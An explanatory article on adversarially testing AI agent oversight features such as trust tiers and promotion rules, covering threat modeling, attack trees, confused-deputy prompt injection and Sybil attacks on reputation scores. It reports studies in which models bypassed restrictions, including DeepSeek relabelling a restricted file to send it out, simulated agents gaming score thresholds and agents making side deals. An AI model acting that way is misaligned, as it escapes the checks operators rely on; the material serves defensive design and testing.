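# Adversarial testing of AI oversight features before deployment

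## Oversight features and why they attract attack

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that produces text and also takes actions such as editing files, sending messages, issuing refunds and placing orders. Whoever runs an agent must decide which actions it may take alone and which need a person's approval. An oversight feature is the rule or mechanism that determines this, for the agent or for the person using it. Some features are small, such as a permission gate, which allows or blocks a single action before it runs. Others are systems of named permission levels, or tiers, that an agent moves up over weeks or months. Adversarial testing means deliberately attacking such a feature before release so that its designers can fix the weaknesses found.

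These features exist because simpler arrangements work badly. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, a design guide from Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, says that most teams give an agent either full access or read-only access. Full access is risky because agents fail unpredictably, and read-only access leaves most of an agent's abilities unused. Letting the agent earn its permissions is a middle course. But somebody may want permissions they haven't earned, which makes the rule for granting them a target.

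### Reputation, autonomy and escalation

These designs often combine three ideas, though each can exist without the others. A reputation tier sorts agents or users by their past conduct. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), which announces a set of open-source security tools, describes a trust score from 0 to 1000 with five behavioural tiers. Graduated autonomy means that people check less of an agent's work at higher tiers. Trust escalation means that permissions widen as evidence of good conduct builds up. A marketplace can display its sellers' reputation tiers without letting the top sellers do anything extra. A company can assign autonomy by type of task without looking at a record, and a bank can raise a credit limit a little every year without defining any tiers.

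The easiest escalation to miss is one that leaves the name of the agent's tier unchanged, because a tester who reads only the list of tiers will overlook it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires the full promotion check for any change that admits even one consequential request that the earlier permissions did not. A higher spending limit, access to more files, or a dropped approval step therefore counts as a promotion, whether or not anyone renamed the tier.

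*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, combines the three ideas under the name "graduated authority". In the proposal, an agent's reputation is its track record, which anyone can look up and check, while trust is a bar that each client sets privately for a particular task. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore still fall short when the stakes are high. Agents with little trust work under mandatory oversight and caps on transaction value, while agents with a strong reputation work with little intervention. In healthcare or critical infrastructure, however, an agent would get access only for the duration of the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

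### How agents climb in published designs

AWS computes a score from 0 to 100 over an agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25%, safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each, and efficiency for 15%. Every new agent starts in the bottom tier, however well it did in tests. An agent moves up only if its score stays above the promotion threshold for the whole window, and that threshold is five points above the floor of the next tier. The top tier begins at 91, so an agent needs 96 to enter it. An agent is demoted immediately if its safety score falls below a separate floor, or if the system detects an injected instruction, meaning text that an outsider planted to steer the agent. The separate floor matters because an agent with zero for safety and full marks for everything else would still score 80, which is enough for the third of the four tiers.

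Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) puts more weight on time and sign-off. Its levels are named after job titles, from Intern to Principal. Before promotion, an agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four as a Junior and eight as a Senior. People must also accept more than 95% of a Junior's recommendations, and a Senior must have no critical incidents. Each promotion also requires passing five gates, which cover performance, security, business value, the incident record and formal sign-off. Only promotion to Principal needs a risk committee's approval.

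Both ladders rate the agent as a whole. *The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) instead assigns trust to each skill. A sales agent can have full freedom to qualify leads while its contract negotiation stays in "shadow", where it drafts actions but never carries them out. Legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds stay behind a gate at every level. No language-model agent may write to the field that records a skill's level. A simple deterministic program may lower the level after a severe regression, but only a person may raise it. The paper leaves open what evidence should persuade that person, so its ladder does not yet have a full promotion rule (the test an agent must pass to move up).

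| Rung | AWS | Cloud Security Alliance | Larsen and Moghaddam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Probation (0–40): read and list only | Intern: observes and reports | Shadow: drafts, never executes |
| Second | Supervised (41–70): may write; a person approves high-risk actions | Junior: recommends; a person approves every action | Assist: a person approves each draft |
| Third | Trusted (71–90): may execute and modify; the system flags anomalies | Senior: acts, then notifies people | Autonomous-sampled: acts; a person spot-checks a fraction |
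| Highest | Autonomous (91–100): full access, audit afterwards | Principal: acts alone within its domain | Full: acts freely, audit afterwards |

In all of these schemes, the evidence for promoting an agent comes from a level where it could do less harm. An AWS agent on probation can only read and list, so the evidence for giving it write access comes only from those actions. A Junior's 95% comes from actions that a person reviewed beforehand. This is decent evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of how the agent would behave with nobody looking, especially when its owner knows how valuable the next level is.

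### A three-tier example

A small invented example has the same structure. An agent starts at Tier 1, where a person approves every action. It moves to Tier 2, with lighter review, after 50 accepted tasks, and to Tier 3 after 200 accepted tasks with an average rating of 4.8 out of 5. At Tier 3 it may spend $5,000 without review.

The rule is less demanding than it sounds. Ten one-star ratings and 190 five-star ratings average exactly 4.8, so an agent can do badly on one task in twenty and still qualify, provided someone accepted the work. The rule also sets no minimum task size and no condition for demotion.

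A $5,000 unreviewed purchase, spread over the 200 tasks needed to qualify for it, comes to $25 a task. If a dishonest owner can produce accepted and well-rated tasks for less than that, by faking ratings or otherwise, one such purchase covers the cost of qualifying, assuming the owner can pocket the full sum and keep it.

*Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how an agent with a good reputation can either preserve it for future income or exploit it now by misbehaving while others still trust it. Tomašev and colleagues stress the case for preserving it, since a damaged reputation limits what an agent can earn later. But this deters misbehaviour only if someone has to bear the damage. In ordinary markets, exclusion, legal liability and the cost of starting again make the damage hard to escape. *Tempting the Agent* argues that these deterrents may be substantially weaker in markets of AI agents.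 If an agent can easily get a new identity, misbehaving becomes more attractive.

### Testing the rule and testing the model

A red team is a group of people or programs that attacks a system so that its owners can repair it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) separates red teaming of a model from red teaming of the whole system around it, and oversight features belong to the system. However, the published designs mostly test the agent. AWS runs each new version of an agent through adversarial cases, and a single unauthorised tool call blocks release. This is a strict test of the agent version, but it does not show whether the scoring rule could promote an agent that does not merit it. The Cloud Security Alliance requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, although a Senior agent can already process refunds within limits and trigger other workflows on its own.

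A perfectly sound model can sit behind a rule that rewards bad conduct. One published formula shows how easily this happens. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, promote an agent skill by skill, using the correction rate: the share of its outputs in a given window that a person had to correct. Call it ρ. Promotion needs

ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago),

and it also needs ρ(now) to be below a fixed ceiling, a passing quality score where a validated scorer exists, and a recorded human authorisation. Read literally, the inequality shuts out a flawless agent. If nobody ever had to correct it, both rates are zero, and zero is not less than zero. An agent that blundered early and then improved gets through. This is presumably an oversight, and a sensible human could adjust the rule. Still, an owner who understood the formula would have a reason to let the agent start badly, and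 no amount of probing the model would bring that to light.

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) went further and tested a rule with no model present. The researchers generated 100 artificial histories of an agent's trust, stability and risk, combined the three into a readiness score, and let the rule assign one of six authority levels. Authority rose one level after three consecutive readings comfortably above the next boundary, and fell only when readiness dropped by more than 0.10 in a single step. When readiness collapsed suddenly, the rule left the agent with more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 of the 20 intervals of decline. When the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals, the average was between 15.9 and 18.9. A more sluggish rule, which compared readiness with a fixed boundary, stayed near 10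 for both sudden and gradual declines. These results don't measure how often real agents decline slowly, but they show a weakness that a designer can fix. The AWS scheme, which demotes at a fixed score, should not have this weakness.

With live models the picture gets more complicated, because a flaw in the rule needs a model that will use it. Abdullah X (2026), in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem*, gave four models a workflow with a restricted file and a tempting route through an outside organisation. The models and tasks stayed the same across six sets of surrounding rules, with 384 episodes under each:

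- With no rule, 12.0% of episodes ended in a violation.
- With an automatic check that consulted the file's current permission label, 5.7% did.
- With a check that consulted the original restriction and any legitimate change to it, none did.
- A detailed written instruction, with nothing to enforce it, also produced none.

All 22 failures of the label check came from the 96 episodes in which an ordinary change to the file could also loosen its label. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of them and Mistral Small 4 for the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini caused none. A team that tested the label check only with either of the last two models would have approved it, and would have found the flaw only after switching models.

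*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) supports the same conclusion. The study placed agents in simulated government offices under three authority structures and used a separate model to judge the transcripts. Depending on the structure, the share of runs with a governance failure ranged from 30% to 87.5% for GPT-5 mini and from 10% to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the two models did worst under different structures. Two of the Qwen models failed in every run under all three. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a study of agents in simulated hierarchies, found that incentives also affect behaviour. Some models that had never made side deals began making them once the leader's role carried a salary, while GPT-4o made none either way. Promotion similarly changes what is at stake for an agent, which is a reason to doubt that good behaviour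 at Tier 1 predicts behaviour at Tier 3.

### Four sources of failure

An outside attacker can exploit the privileges an agent has earned honestly instead of earning their own, for example by planting instructions in a document the agent will read. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a party with valid credentials into misusing them. A long clean record offers no protection because the record is genuine, and it makes the agent a better target.

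The self-interested user is a legitimate participant who wants to reach the higher tier as easily as possible. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. In the three-tier example, that might mean delivering 200 tiny but real orders. Such a user may break no rule, so the behaviour is hard to call an attack and testers can easily overlook it.

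Agents also fail on their own. Some make mistakes, most plausibly when promotion brings work unlike what they did before. Others game the rule. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes simulated "threshold dancers", which are programmed to aim for a score just above the limit at which the system would freeze them. In the experiment with the restricted file, DeepSeek found a loophole without being told to look for one. In one run it noticed that the file's current label blocked the better route, relabelled the file and sent it out. Abdullah X declines to call this deception or a stable trait, and what it is called hardly matters to the designer of the gate.

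The operator can also undo a good rule for the sake of convenience. The Cloud Security Alliance lists approval fatigue among the main risks at the Junior level, yet it promotes Juniors based on their acceptance rate, which tired approvers inflate. Weber and Taneja note that a low correction rate may mean a competent agent or a reviewer who has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting known cases to find out which. The AWS score has a similar weakness. Operator rejections cap its safety component, so a 30% rejection rate limits it to 70, and an operator who approves everything removes the cap. Operators do seem to check less as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic figures in which full automatic approval in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, rises from roughly 20% of new users' sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions,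 though well-founded trust would produce the same increase.

Operators can do worse than approve work without checking it. In one simulation in *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), the organisation hosting a shared platform ignored its own agents' offences, erased them from the log and convicted innocent agents belonging to others. The agents neither noticed nor corrected this. In the three-tier example, the operator is tempted for a more ordinary reason. Tier 1 reviews take staff time, and the quickest way to shorten the queue is to count every task that nobody objected to as accepted.

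## Building a threat model from the design document

A careful reader can tell from the design document, without a running agent, that the three-tier example has no condition for demotion and that Weber and Taneja's formula excludes an agent that has never erred. At that stage, fixing either flaw only means editing a paragraph. A threat model makes this reading systematic. It is a structured account of what the designers want to protect, who might attack it, and by which routes.

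### Assets, transitions and inputs

A threat model starts with a list of assets. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, lists sensitive data, credentials, the machines the agent runs on and the integrity of its behaviour, and adds that logs need protection too. In the three-tier example, the obvious asset is the right to spend $5,000 without review. The record of ratings is also an asset, because whoever controls it controls that right. So is the reviewers' attention, because if nobody has time to check Tier 1, it effectively becomes Tier 3.

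The next step is to list possible attackers, and copying a general list is risky. Dehghantanha's list, for example, includes outsiders, people who plant malicious content, suppliers of tampered components, insiders and hijacked services, but not the agent's own owner, whose only motive is to get a promotion.

The designer then draws the tiers as states and every way of moving between them as an arrow. The document for the three-tier example describes two moves, both to a higher tier. A complete drawing also needs arrows for registering, losing a tier, closing an account and coming back, selling the account, and replacing the model behind it. The software will still do something in any situation the document omits. For example, an owner who swaps in a different model probably keeps Tier 3 because nobody decided otherwise.

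Each arrow depends on inputs, and for each input the designer notes who can write it. "Write" is literal here: whose hand or software puts the value in the field? The designer then considers how someone could forge, buy, replay or withhold that input. If customers accept and rate the tasks, the result might look like this:

| Input | Who writes it | Forge | Buy | Replay | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
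| Accepted tasks | Customers | Owner poses as customers | Owner pays customers to accept | One delivery counts twice | Customers don't bother to reject bad work |
| Ratings | Customers | Fake accounts give five stars | Discounts for five stars | A new model inherits old ratings | Refunds keep unhappy customers quiet |
| Identity | Whoever registers | False registration details | Purchase of an established account | Reuse of an old credential | Owner hides a link to a banned account |
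| Incident reports | Staff and customers | A rival files false reports | Owner pays a victim for silence | A rival refiles a settled complaint | Nobody files |

This exercise can catch flaws like the one Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond the Mandate*. They analysed Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a set of rules that lets shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. In Google's reference implementation, each payment carries a field of risk information, which can include a claim that the buyer has already passed an extra identity check. The shopping agent fills in this field, and no verifier checks where the values came from. A fraudster who runs the agent can therefore report a low risk and a completed check while the protocol's signatures remain valid. Asking who writes the field exposes the flaw. The recommended fix is to accept risk information only if it is signed and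 comes from an authorised source.

Some inputs come from systems the designer cannot change. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes systems that one organisation governs, systems that several organisations share under agreed rules, and open environments with no central authority. At each step, the deploying organisation can apply fewer of the controls itself. If a promotion rule imports ratings from another marketplace, the operator can discount or ignore them but can't change how that marketplace collects them.

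### STRIDE

STRIDE is a checklist of six classes of threat, which an analyst applies to each component and data flow in a system. The name comes from their initials:

- Spoofing is pretending to be someone else, as when an owner poses as a satisfied customer.
- Tampering is altering data, such as the stored average rating.
- Repudiation is denying an action afterwards, as when a reviewer disowns an approval and no log can settle the matter.
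- Information disclosure is the exposure of something secret, such as which tasks the operator will audit.
- Denial of service is making something unavailable, for instance by flooding reviewers with requests.
- Elevation of privilege is gaining rights that one should not have.

The last class, elevation of privilege, is hard to apply to promotion rules because in ordinary software it usually means that somebody got around a check. An owner who delivers 200 tiny orders passes the check, and the system grants the privilege as designed. An analyst could correctly report that the promotion code works and still miss the exploit. To avoid this, the designers have to define "undeserved" before they start. They might say that an agent doesn't deserve Tier 3 if it would fail a full review of the kind of purchase that Tier 3 allows.

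### An attack tree for Tier 3

STRIDE produces a list of threats but doesn't show which to fix first. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, described a way to rank them. The attacker's goal sits at the top of the tree, and the branches are ways of reaching it. Where the branches are alternatives, the goal costs as much as the cheapest one. Where the attacker needs several things at once, their costs add up. A small tree for the three-tier example, with invented costs, looks like this:

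- Reach Tier 3 without deserving it (any one branch is enough): **$900**
  - Do trivial real work (needs both): $900
    - Complete 200 tiny orders at a loss of $4 each: $800
    - Refund unhappy customers before they leave a rating: $100
  - Stage the work (needs both): $1,500
    - Set up 20 customer accounts at $15 each: $300
    - Pay the platform's fee of $6 on each of 200 sham orders: $1,200
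  - Buy an established Tier 3 account: $2,000
  - Bribe an employee to change the tier: $10,000
  - Break into the ratings database: $25,000

Trivial work is the cheapest branch, so the designers address it first. Suppose they count only orders above a minimum size, which raises the cost of that branch to $6,000. Staging the work then becomes the cheapest route to the goal at $1,500, so the fix adds only $600 to the attacker's cost. Similarly, in Schneier's example of a safe, raising the price of bribing its owner from $20,000 to $80,000 raises the cost of the attack only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten him.

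Two more repairs would raise the cost of every branch above the $5,000 prize. The designers could also shrink the prize by capping total unreviewed spending at $500, which would leave no branch profitable. A $500 cap on each purchase would be much weaker, since two purchases would cover the cost of the cheapest branch.

The ranking depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the platform's fee were $2 instead of $6, staging would cost $700 and become the first priority, so the fee is worth looking up before anybody writes code. Schneier also recommends combining the tree with what is known about the attackers, such as their skill, access and appetite for risk. Most people would be unwilling to commit bribery or burglary, but tiny orders break no rule, so more people would be willing to try the cheapest branch than any other.

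Schneier found that people often worry about the wrong part of a system. Users of an email encryption program argued about the length of its keys when an attacker could more easily record their keystrokes. The ratings database may attract similarly misplaced concern. It looks like the thing to protect, but attacking it is the most expensive branch of the attack tree.

Each goal needs its own tree. This one leaves out an attacker who never reaches Tier 3 but benefits from someone else's Tier 3 rights. That attack belongs under a different goal, "spend $5,000 without review".

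### Whether a right can leak

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) formalizes the question of whether a right, such as the right to spend $5,000, could ever reach someone who should not hold it. Its model is a table with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A starting table is unsafe for a given right if some sequence of commands would put that right into a cell that lacked it.

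A right counts as leaked even if a program holds it only for a moment, because a program with brief read access can still copy the file. Access granted for a single task therefore needs the same analysis as a permanent promotion.

Useful systems grant rights on purpose, so Harrison and colleagues suggest deleting the trustworthy subjects from the table before looking for leaks. An analyst can use this method to test a tier scheme quickly. In Larsen and Moghaddam's design, only a person may raise a skill's level, so no skill can gain a level once the analyst deletes that person. In the three-tier example, customers' ratings trigger promotion automatically, so the spending right can still spread after the analyst deletes every employee.

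The paper's main result is that no algorithm can decide safety for every system of this kind. The proof uses the commands to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. A chain of subjects represents the tape, and each subject's rights over itself record the symbol at that position. Another right marks the machine's position and state. Each move of the machine becomes one command, and a particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could detect every leak could therefore also determine whether any machine ever reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew to be impossible.

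The theorem rules out a universal procedure, but a designer may still be able to prove that one particular scheme is safe. Restricting the commands also helps. If each command performs only one step, it cannot both create a subject and give it rights, so creating many subjects gains an attacker nothing. The shortest leak then has a limited length. For g kinds of right, s subjects and o objects, the 1976 paper puts it at no more than

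g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1

commands, or 166 for three rights, four subjects and ten objects. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found that the original analysis of this case wrongly ignored the effect of deletions, and they corrected the proof. The number is therefore best taken as a rough guide to the size of the search.

Harrison and colleagues considered one-step systems too limited to be of much practical interest. They also showed that safety is decidable when no command can create anything, though the check may be extremely slow. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system that same year in which the checking time grows only in proportion to the system's size.

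If a tier scheme has a fixed list of agents, three tiers and no delegation, a program can probably check every reachable arrangement of rights. The check gets harder when agents can create sub-agents and pass rights to them, which is a good reason to forbid or cap this at first. Even a perfect check would show only who can obtain a right, not whether the ratings behind a promotion were honest.

### The confused deputy

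A program can also cause harm with a right it is supposed to have. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Its compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote it. The user had no permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the user's authority from its own. Unless the analyst modeled indirect access, a leak analysis could easily pass this system, because the user never acquires a new right.

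Hardy's explanation of the cause applies directly to promotions. The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. To foresee the problem, the programmers would have had to re-examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Much the same is true of an agent that has just reached Tier 3. Following instructions found in an email was fairly harmless while a person approved each action, but it becomes dangerous once the agent is promoted, even though the agent itself hasn't changed.

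Tymshare first let the compiler declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities. A capability is a reference that both identifies an object and carries permission to use it. The compiler would write debugging output using only a capability that the user had supplied. Similarly, an agent that receives a payment request by email would need the sender to supply the authority to pay, which a stranger does not have. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk developed the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks, which gives designers a property they can try to prove.

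The problem persists in agent systems. Aviv and colleagues describe a shared platform where the service that issues payment credentials authorizes requests based on the channel they arrive on. A merchant with a legitimate channel can get the service to perform operations reserved for other roles, and the log will identify only the platform. They propose that every call carry a signed statement identifying the caller, its role and the transaction. In a threat model, this means adding a column to the list of privileged actions that records whose authority each action uses.

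### What the agent-specific schemes add

In December 2025, OWASP, an open-source security community, published a list of the ten main risks for AI agents, with input from more than 100 contributors. The risks are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. Identity and privilege abuse is the most closely related to tiers. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's guide to that entry, gives the example of attackers who register a fake persona such as "Admin Helper" to inherit trust.

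*Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) introduced MAESTRO, which divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the wider ecosystem of agents. The analyst looks for threats within each layer and for chains of threats that span several layers.

The case for these schemes rests mainly on attacks that pass through several components. Schneider (2026), in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, gives the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An analyst who applies STRIDE separately to the email intake, document retrieval, planner and tools may find each of them acceptable, although an attack can pass through all four. But Schneider also says that applying STRIDE to the whole path reveals the problem, so the fault lies partly in how people use the checklist. Bishop Fox's *Taking MAESTRO in STRIDE* instead attributes the poor fit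 to an agent being a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once.

Chains can also widen permissions. In one demonstration by Aviv and colleagues, a user wants to spend no more than $50 on a camera. An update has loosened the instructions of the sub-agent that checks spending limits, so it now accepts plausible excuses. The merchant's catalogue contains one, and its price tool returns a range of up to $80. The user sees no warning and authorises the higher limit. A reviewer might approve any of these steps on its own.

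Dehghantanha proposes several measures of exposure. One of them, privilege escalation distance, uses a graph of which parts of a system can influence which others. If U is the set of untrusted inputs and Π the set of privileged actions, then

PED = min dist(u, π), over all u in U and π in Π,

where dist counts the steps on the shortest path. A higher value should mean more barriers. Take an agent that pays invoices. At Tier 1, an invoice influences the agent, the agent's request goes to a reviewer, and the reviewer releases the payment, so the distance is three. At Tier 3 there is no reviewer and the distance is two. Dehghantanha treats the graph as fixed for each deployment, but a promotion changes it, so a tier scheme needs a separate value for each tier.

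By default every step counts the same, so a reviewer who reads nothing adds as much distance as one who reads everything. Weighting each step by how hard it is to get past would fix this and make the measure similar to an attack tree. Another proposed measure, the expected financial loss under a given attack over a fixed period, is easier to compare with a $5,000 limit. Dehghantanha describes how to compute all the measures but reports no values for real systems.

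Aviv and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether the newer methods find more flaws. They used MAESTRO to build a catalogue of 48 threats to the payment protocol, then ran STRIDE-GPT, a tool that automates STRIDE with a language model, once on each of five system designs. The 124 threat scenarios it generated fully covered 19 of the 48 threats, partly covered 13 and missed 16. Two outside annotators reviewed the 16 missed threats and, after settling one disagreement, judged them all valid and distinct. None of the 124 scenarios described a threat missing from the catalogue.

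This evidence supports MAESTRO, but the comparison favored it because the researchers scored STRIDE against their own catalogue and compared careful human work with single runs of an automated tool. A skilled team using STRIDE might have done better. STRIDE-GPT found at least part of eight of the nine threats in which someone acts under false authority, the group closest to stolen or borrowed privileges. It did worst on accountability threats, such as missing audit trails, finding three of seven. STRIDE therefore looks like a sound starting point for a tier scheme, with extra attention to logs.

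Other evidence is weaker. In *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* (2026), Leath and Huang built MAESTRO into a code scanner and ran it on an example agent. The scanner identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, including a route from a user's message to commands on the host machine. They argue that STRIDE alone would have missed such routes, but they ran no controlled comparison, and Huang created MAESTRO. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) asserts that older frameworks overlook an agent's reasoning. *ASTRIDE* (2025), which extends STRIDE to agents, compares itself with rival tools in a table of features.

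Lists can also give false confidence. In May 2026 OWASP mapped its ten risks to AIUC-1, a standard that outside auditors use to certify agents. Schneider points to OWASP's warning that the mapping "identifies relevance, not sufficiency". An operator could meet every requirement listed under identity and privilege abuse and still promote an agent on the basis of 200 tiny orders.

### Attacks that nobody imagined

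A threat model contains only the attacks that its authors thought of. Schneier accepts this, and suggests giving the attack tree to someone else to extend, repeatedly if necessary and perhaps over several months. A better method is to have a second team start from the design document without seeing the first team's tree, because the overlap between their lists can then be used to estimate the total number of attacks. Suppose one team finds 20 attacks, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's attacks. If it also found half of all attacks, there are about 30 in total, and the teams have found 25 of them. This estimate assumes that the teams think independently. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the true number is probably higher.

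Different methods also miss different flaws. Aviv and colleagues built a scanner that combines a check of the code, a comparison of what the different roles expect, and simulated attacks. They tested it on 18 planted flaws from their own catalogue. Each technique caught at least one flaw that the other two missed, and together they caught 14 of the 18, so testing can miss a threat even when it is already on the list.

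Designers can take attacks from libraries of past incidents instead of having to imagine them. OWASP says it wrote its entries in response to real events, and links goal hijacking to EchoLeak and tool misuse to an incident involving Amazon's Q assistant. Tier schemes for agents are too new to have much history, so their designers will have to use incidents from online marketplaces, credit and social media. Incident libraries also can't include attacks that nobody detected, and a well-executed climb to Tier 3 could go undetected because the agent's record would look just like a good one.

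Automated search can try more combinations than any team, and simulations can look for loopholes in the promotion rule itself. When a language model writes the threat list, however, the number of threats means little. *AegisShield* (2025) describes a tool that produces three threats for each of the six STRIDE classes, so it lists 18 on every run, however many weaknesses the system has. Its comparison with expert-written lists relied mainly on word counts, which don't measure the quality of either list.

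Automation may be more useful for keeping a threat model current. Leath and Huang report that threat models become outdated as developers add tools or edit an agent's instructions, and their scanner can limit its report to the threats each code change introduces. For a tier scheme, the same check should run whenever someone raises a limit or drops an approval step. Sometimes, though, people have already foreseen the threat. Twitter's staff, for example, warned about impersonation before the company began selling verification badges in 2022.

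## Testing reputation scores against fake and discarded identities

In the attack tree for the three-tier example, a staged climb to Tier 3 cost $1,500, based on invented prices. In 2026 two groups of researchers priced similar attacks using records from markets where AI agents sell services. The price depends heavily on the formula that turns ratings or payments into a score, and a designer can calculate much of that price before launch.

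### Ways to corrupt a record

In a textbook chapter, Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) analyse three threats to reputation systems: phantom feedback from fake accounts, users who escape a bad reputation by opening a new account, and lazy or dishonest raters.

Phantom feedback from fake accounts is a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many to sway a system that counts participants. The attacker needs no accomplices, so the attack is only as difficult or expensive as creating accounts and getting their ratings accepted.

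Starting afresh under a new name is whitewashing, and the three-tier rule rewards it. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, the number of five-star ratings it needs to reach an average of τ is

k = n(τ − m) / (5 − τ).

An agent with 180 ratings averaging 4.5 needs another 270 five-star ratings to reach 4.8. It needs only 200 well-rated tasks under a new name, so its owner saves work by discarding the old record.

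When the threshold is near the top of the scale, false complaints against a rival move an average much more than praise does. With 200 existing ratings, it takes 100 five-star ratings to lift an average from 4.7 to 4.8, but only six one-star ratings to pull an average of 4.9 below 4.8. The three-tier rule has no condition for demotion, so false complaints can only delay a rival's promotion. Once the designers add a demotion rule, attackers will have more reason to file them, so the repair needs its own test.

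Two owners can also inflate each other's scores. *Internet 3.0* (Krishanamachari and Rajesh, 2025), a proposal for ranking agents across the web, describes one version called "usage pumping", in which agents call one another repeatedly to fake a high volume of work. An agent that receives calls can confirm how many it got, which exposes a caller who invents calls but not two owners who have agreed on the numbers. To catch such owners, the proposal relies on spotting tight clusters with sudden bursts of mutual calls, and on random audits of perhaps 1–5% of the records.

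Finally, an owner can buy an established identity. Its ratings are genuine and won't reveal the purchase, so a tester has to check who controls the account.

### Why newcomers pay for cheap identities

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) worked out how much whitewashing harms everyone else. In their model, the system pairs participants at random in each round, and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. When a cheat meets a cooperator, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. After every round, newcomers replace a fraction α of the participants. Everyone can see the full history of a name, but not who is behind it.

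If names are permanent, a mild rule is enough to sustain cooperation: cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round, and cooperate with everyone else. Free name changes defeat this rule, because a participant can cheat, collect a payoff of 2 and return as a newcomer with no record. In theory, the whole community could deter this by threatening to stop cooperating forever after a single offence, but then one accidental offence, such as a mistyped key, would end all cooperation in the market.

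What survives occasional mistakes is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate, while veterans cheat them some or all of the time. A veteran who misbehaves and takes a new name has to pay the dues again, which removes the temptation. With a large population and rare mistakes, the average payoff per round is

1 − α/(2 − α),

against 1 for full cooperation. If a tenth of the participants leave each round, that comes to about 0.95. They also proved that, for moderate turnover, no stable arrangement does appreciably better. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable wherever names are free.

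Tier 1 is a form of dues, though not the most efficient one. In the model, starting newcomers with low stakes wastes more than having them transfer value to veterans. Reviewing every action at Tier 1 uses staff time and transfers nothing. But the review also reveals whether an agent is competent, a benefit the model doesn't count because it treats everyone as equally competent.

An alternative is to charge for each identity, but a fee large enough to deter a rich cheat also keeps out honest participants with little money. Friedman and Resnick prefer an identifier that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks who is applying, then signs the new identifier without seeing it, much as someone could sign a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary knows that the person has an identifier but not which one. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply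 to owners, since one owner may have good reasons to run many agents.

Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, recounts computer scientist John Douceur's result that without a central authority to vouch for identities, nobody can prevent Sybil attacks except under unrealistic assumptions. A company that runs its own marketplace can be that authority, which gives it an advantage over an open registry.

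Even an identifier limited to one per person can be sold. Friedman and Resnick cite models by the economist Steven Tadelis in which trade in names makes reputations less informative but not worthless, and the prospect of selling a good name also keeps its owner honest until the end.

### Why a neutral formula fails

Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation score can resist Sybil attacks. A score is symmetric if, as Traupman puts it, relabelling the participants leaves reputations unchanged, so the score depends only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the participants are. An average rating is symmetric because it treats every customer alike, and no adjustment to the average can remove this weakness.

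An attacker can create enough fake accounts to copy the entire market, with a fake counterpart for every buyer, seller and rating. A symmetric formula cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it gives the best seller and its fake counterpart the same score. A real attacker would rarely need to go this far, but the possibility means that no symmetric formula can be fully resistant to fake accounts.

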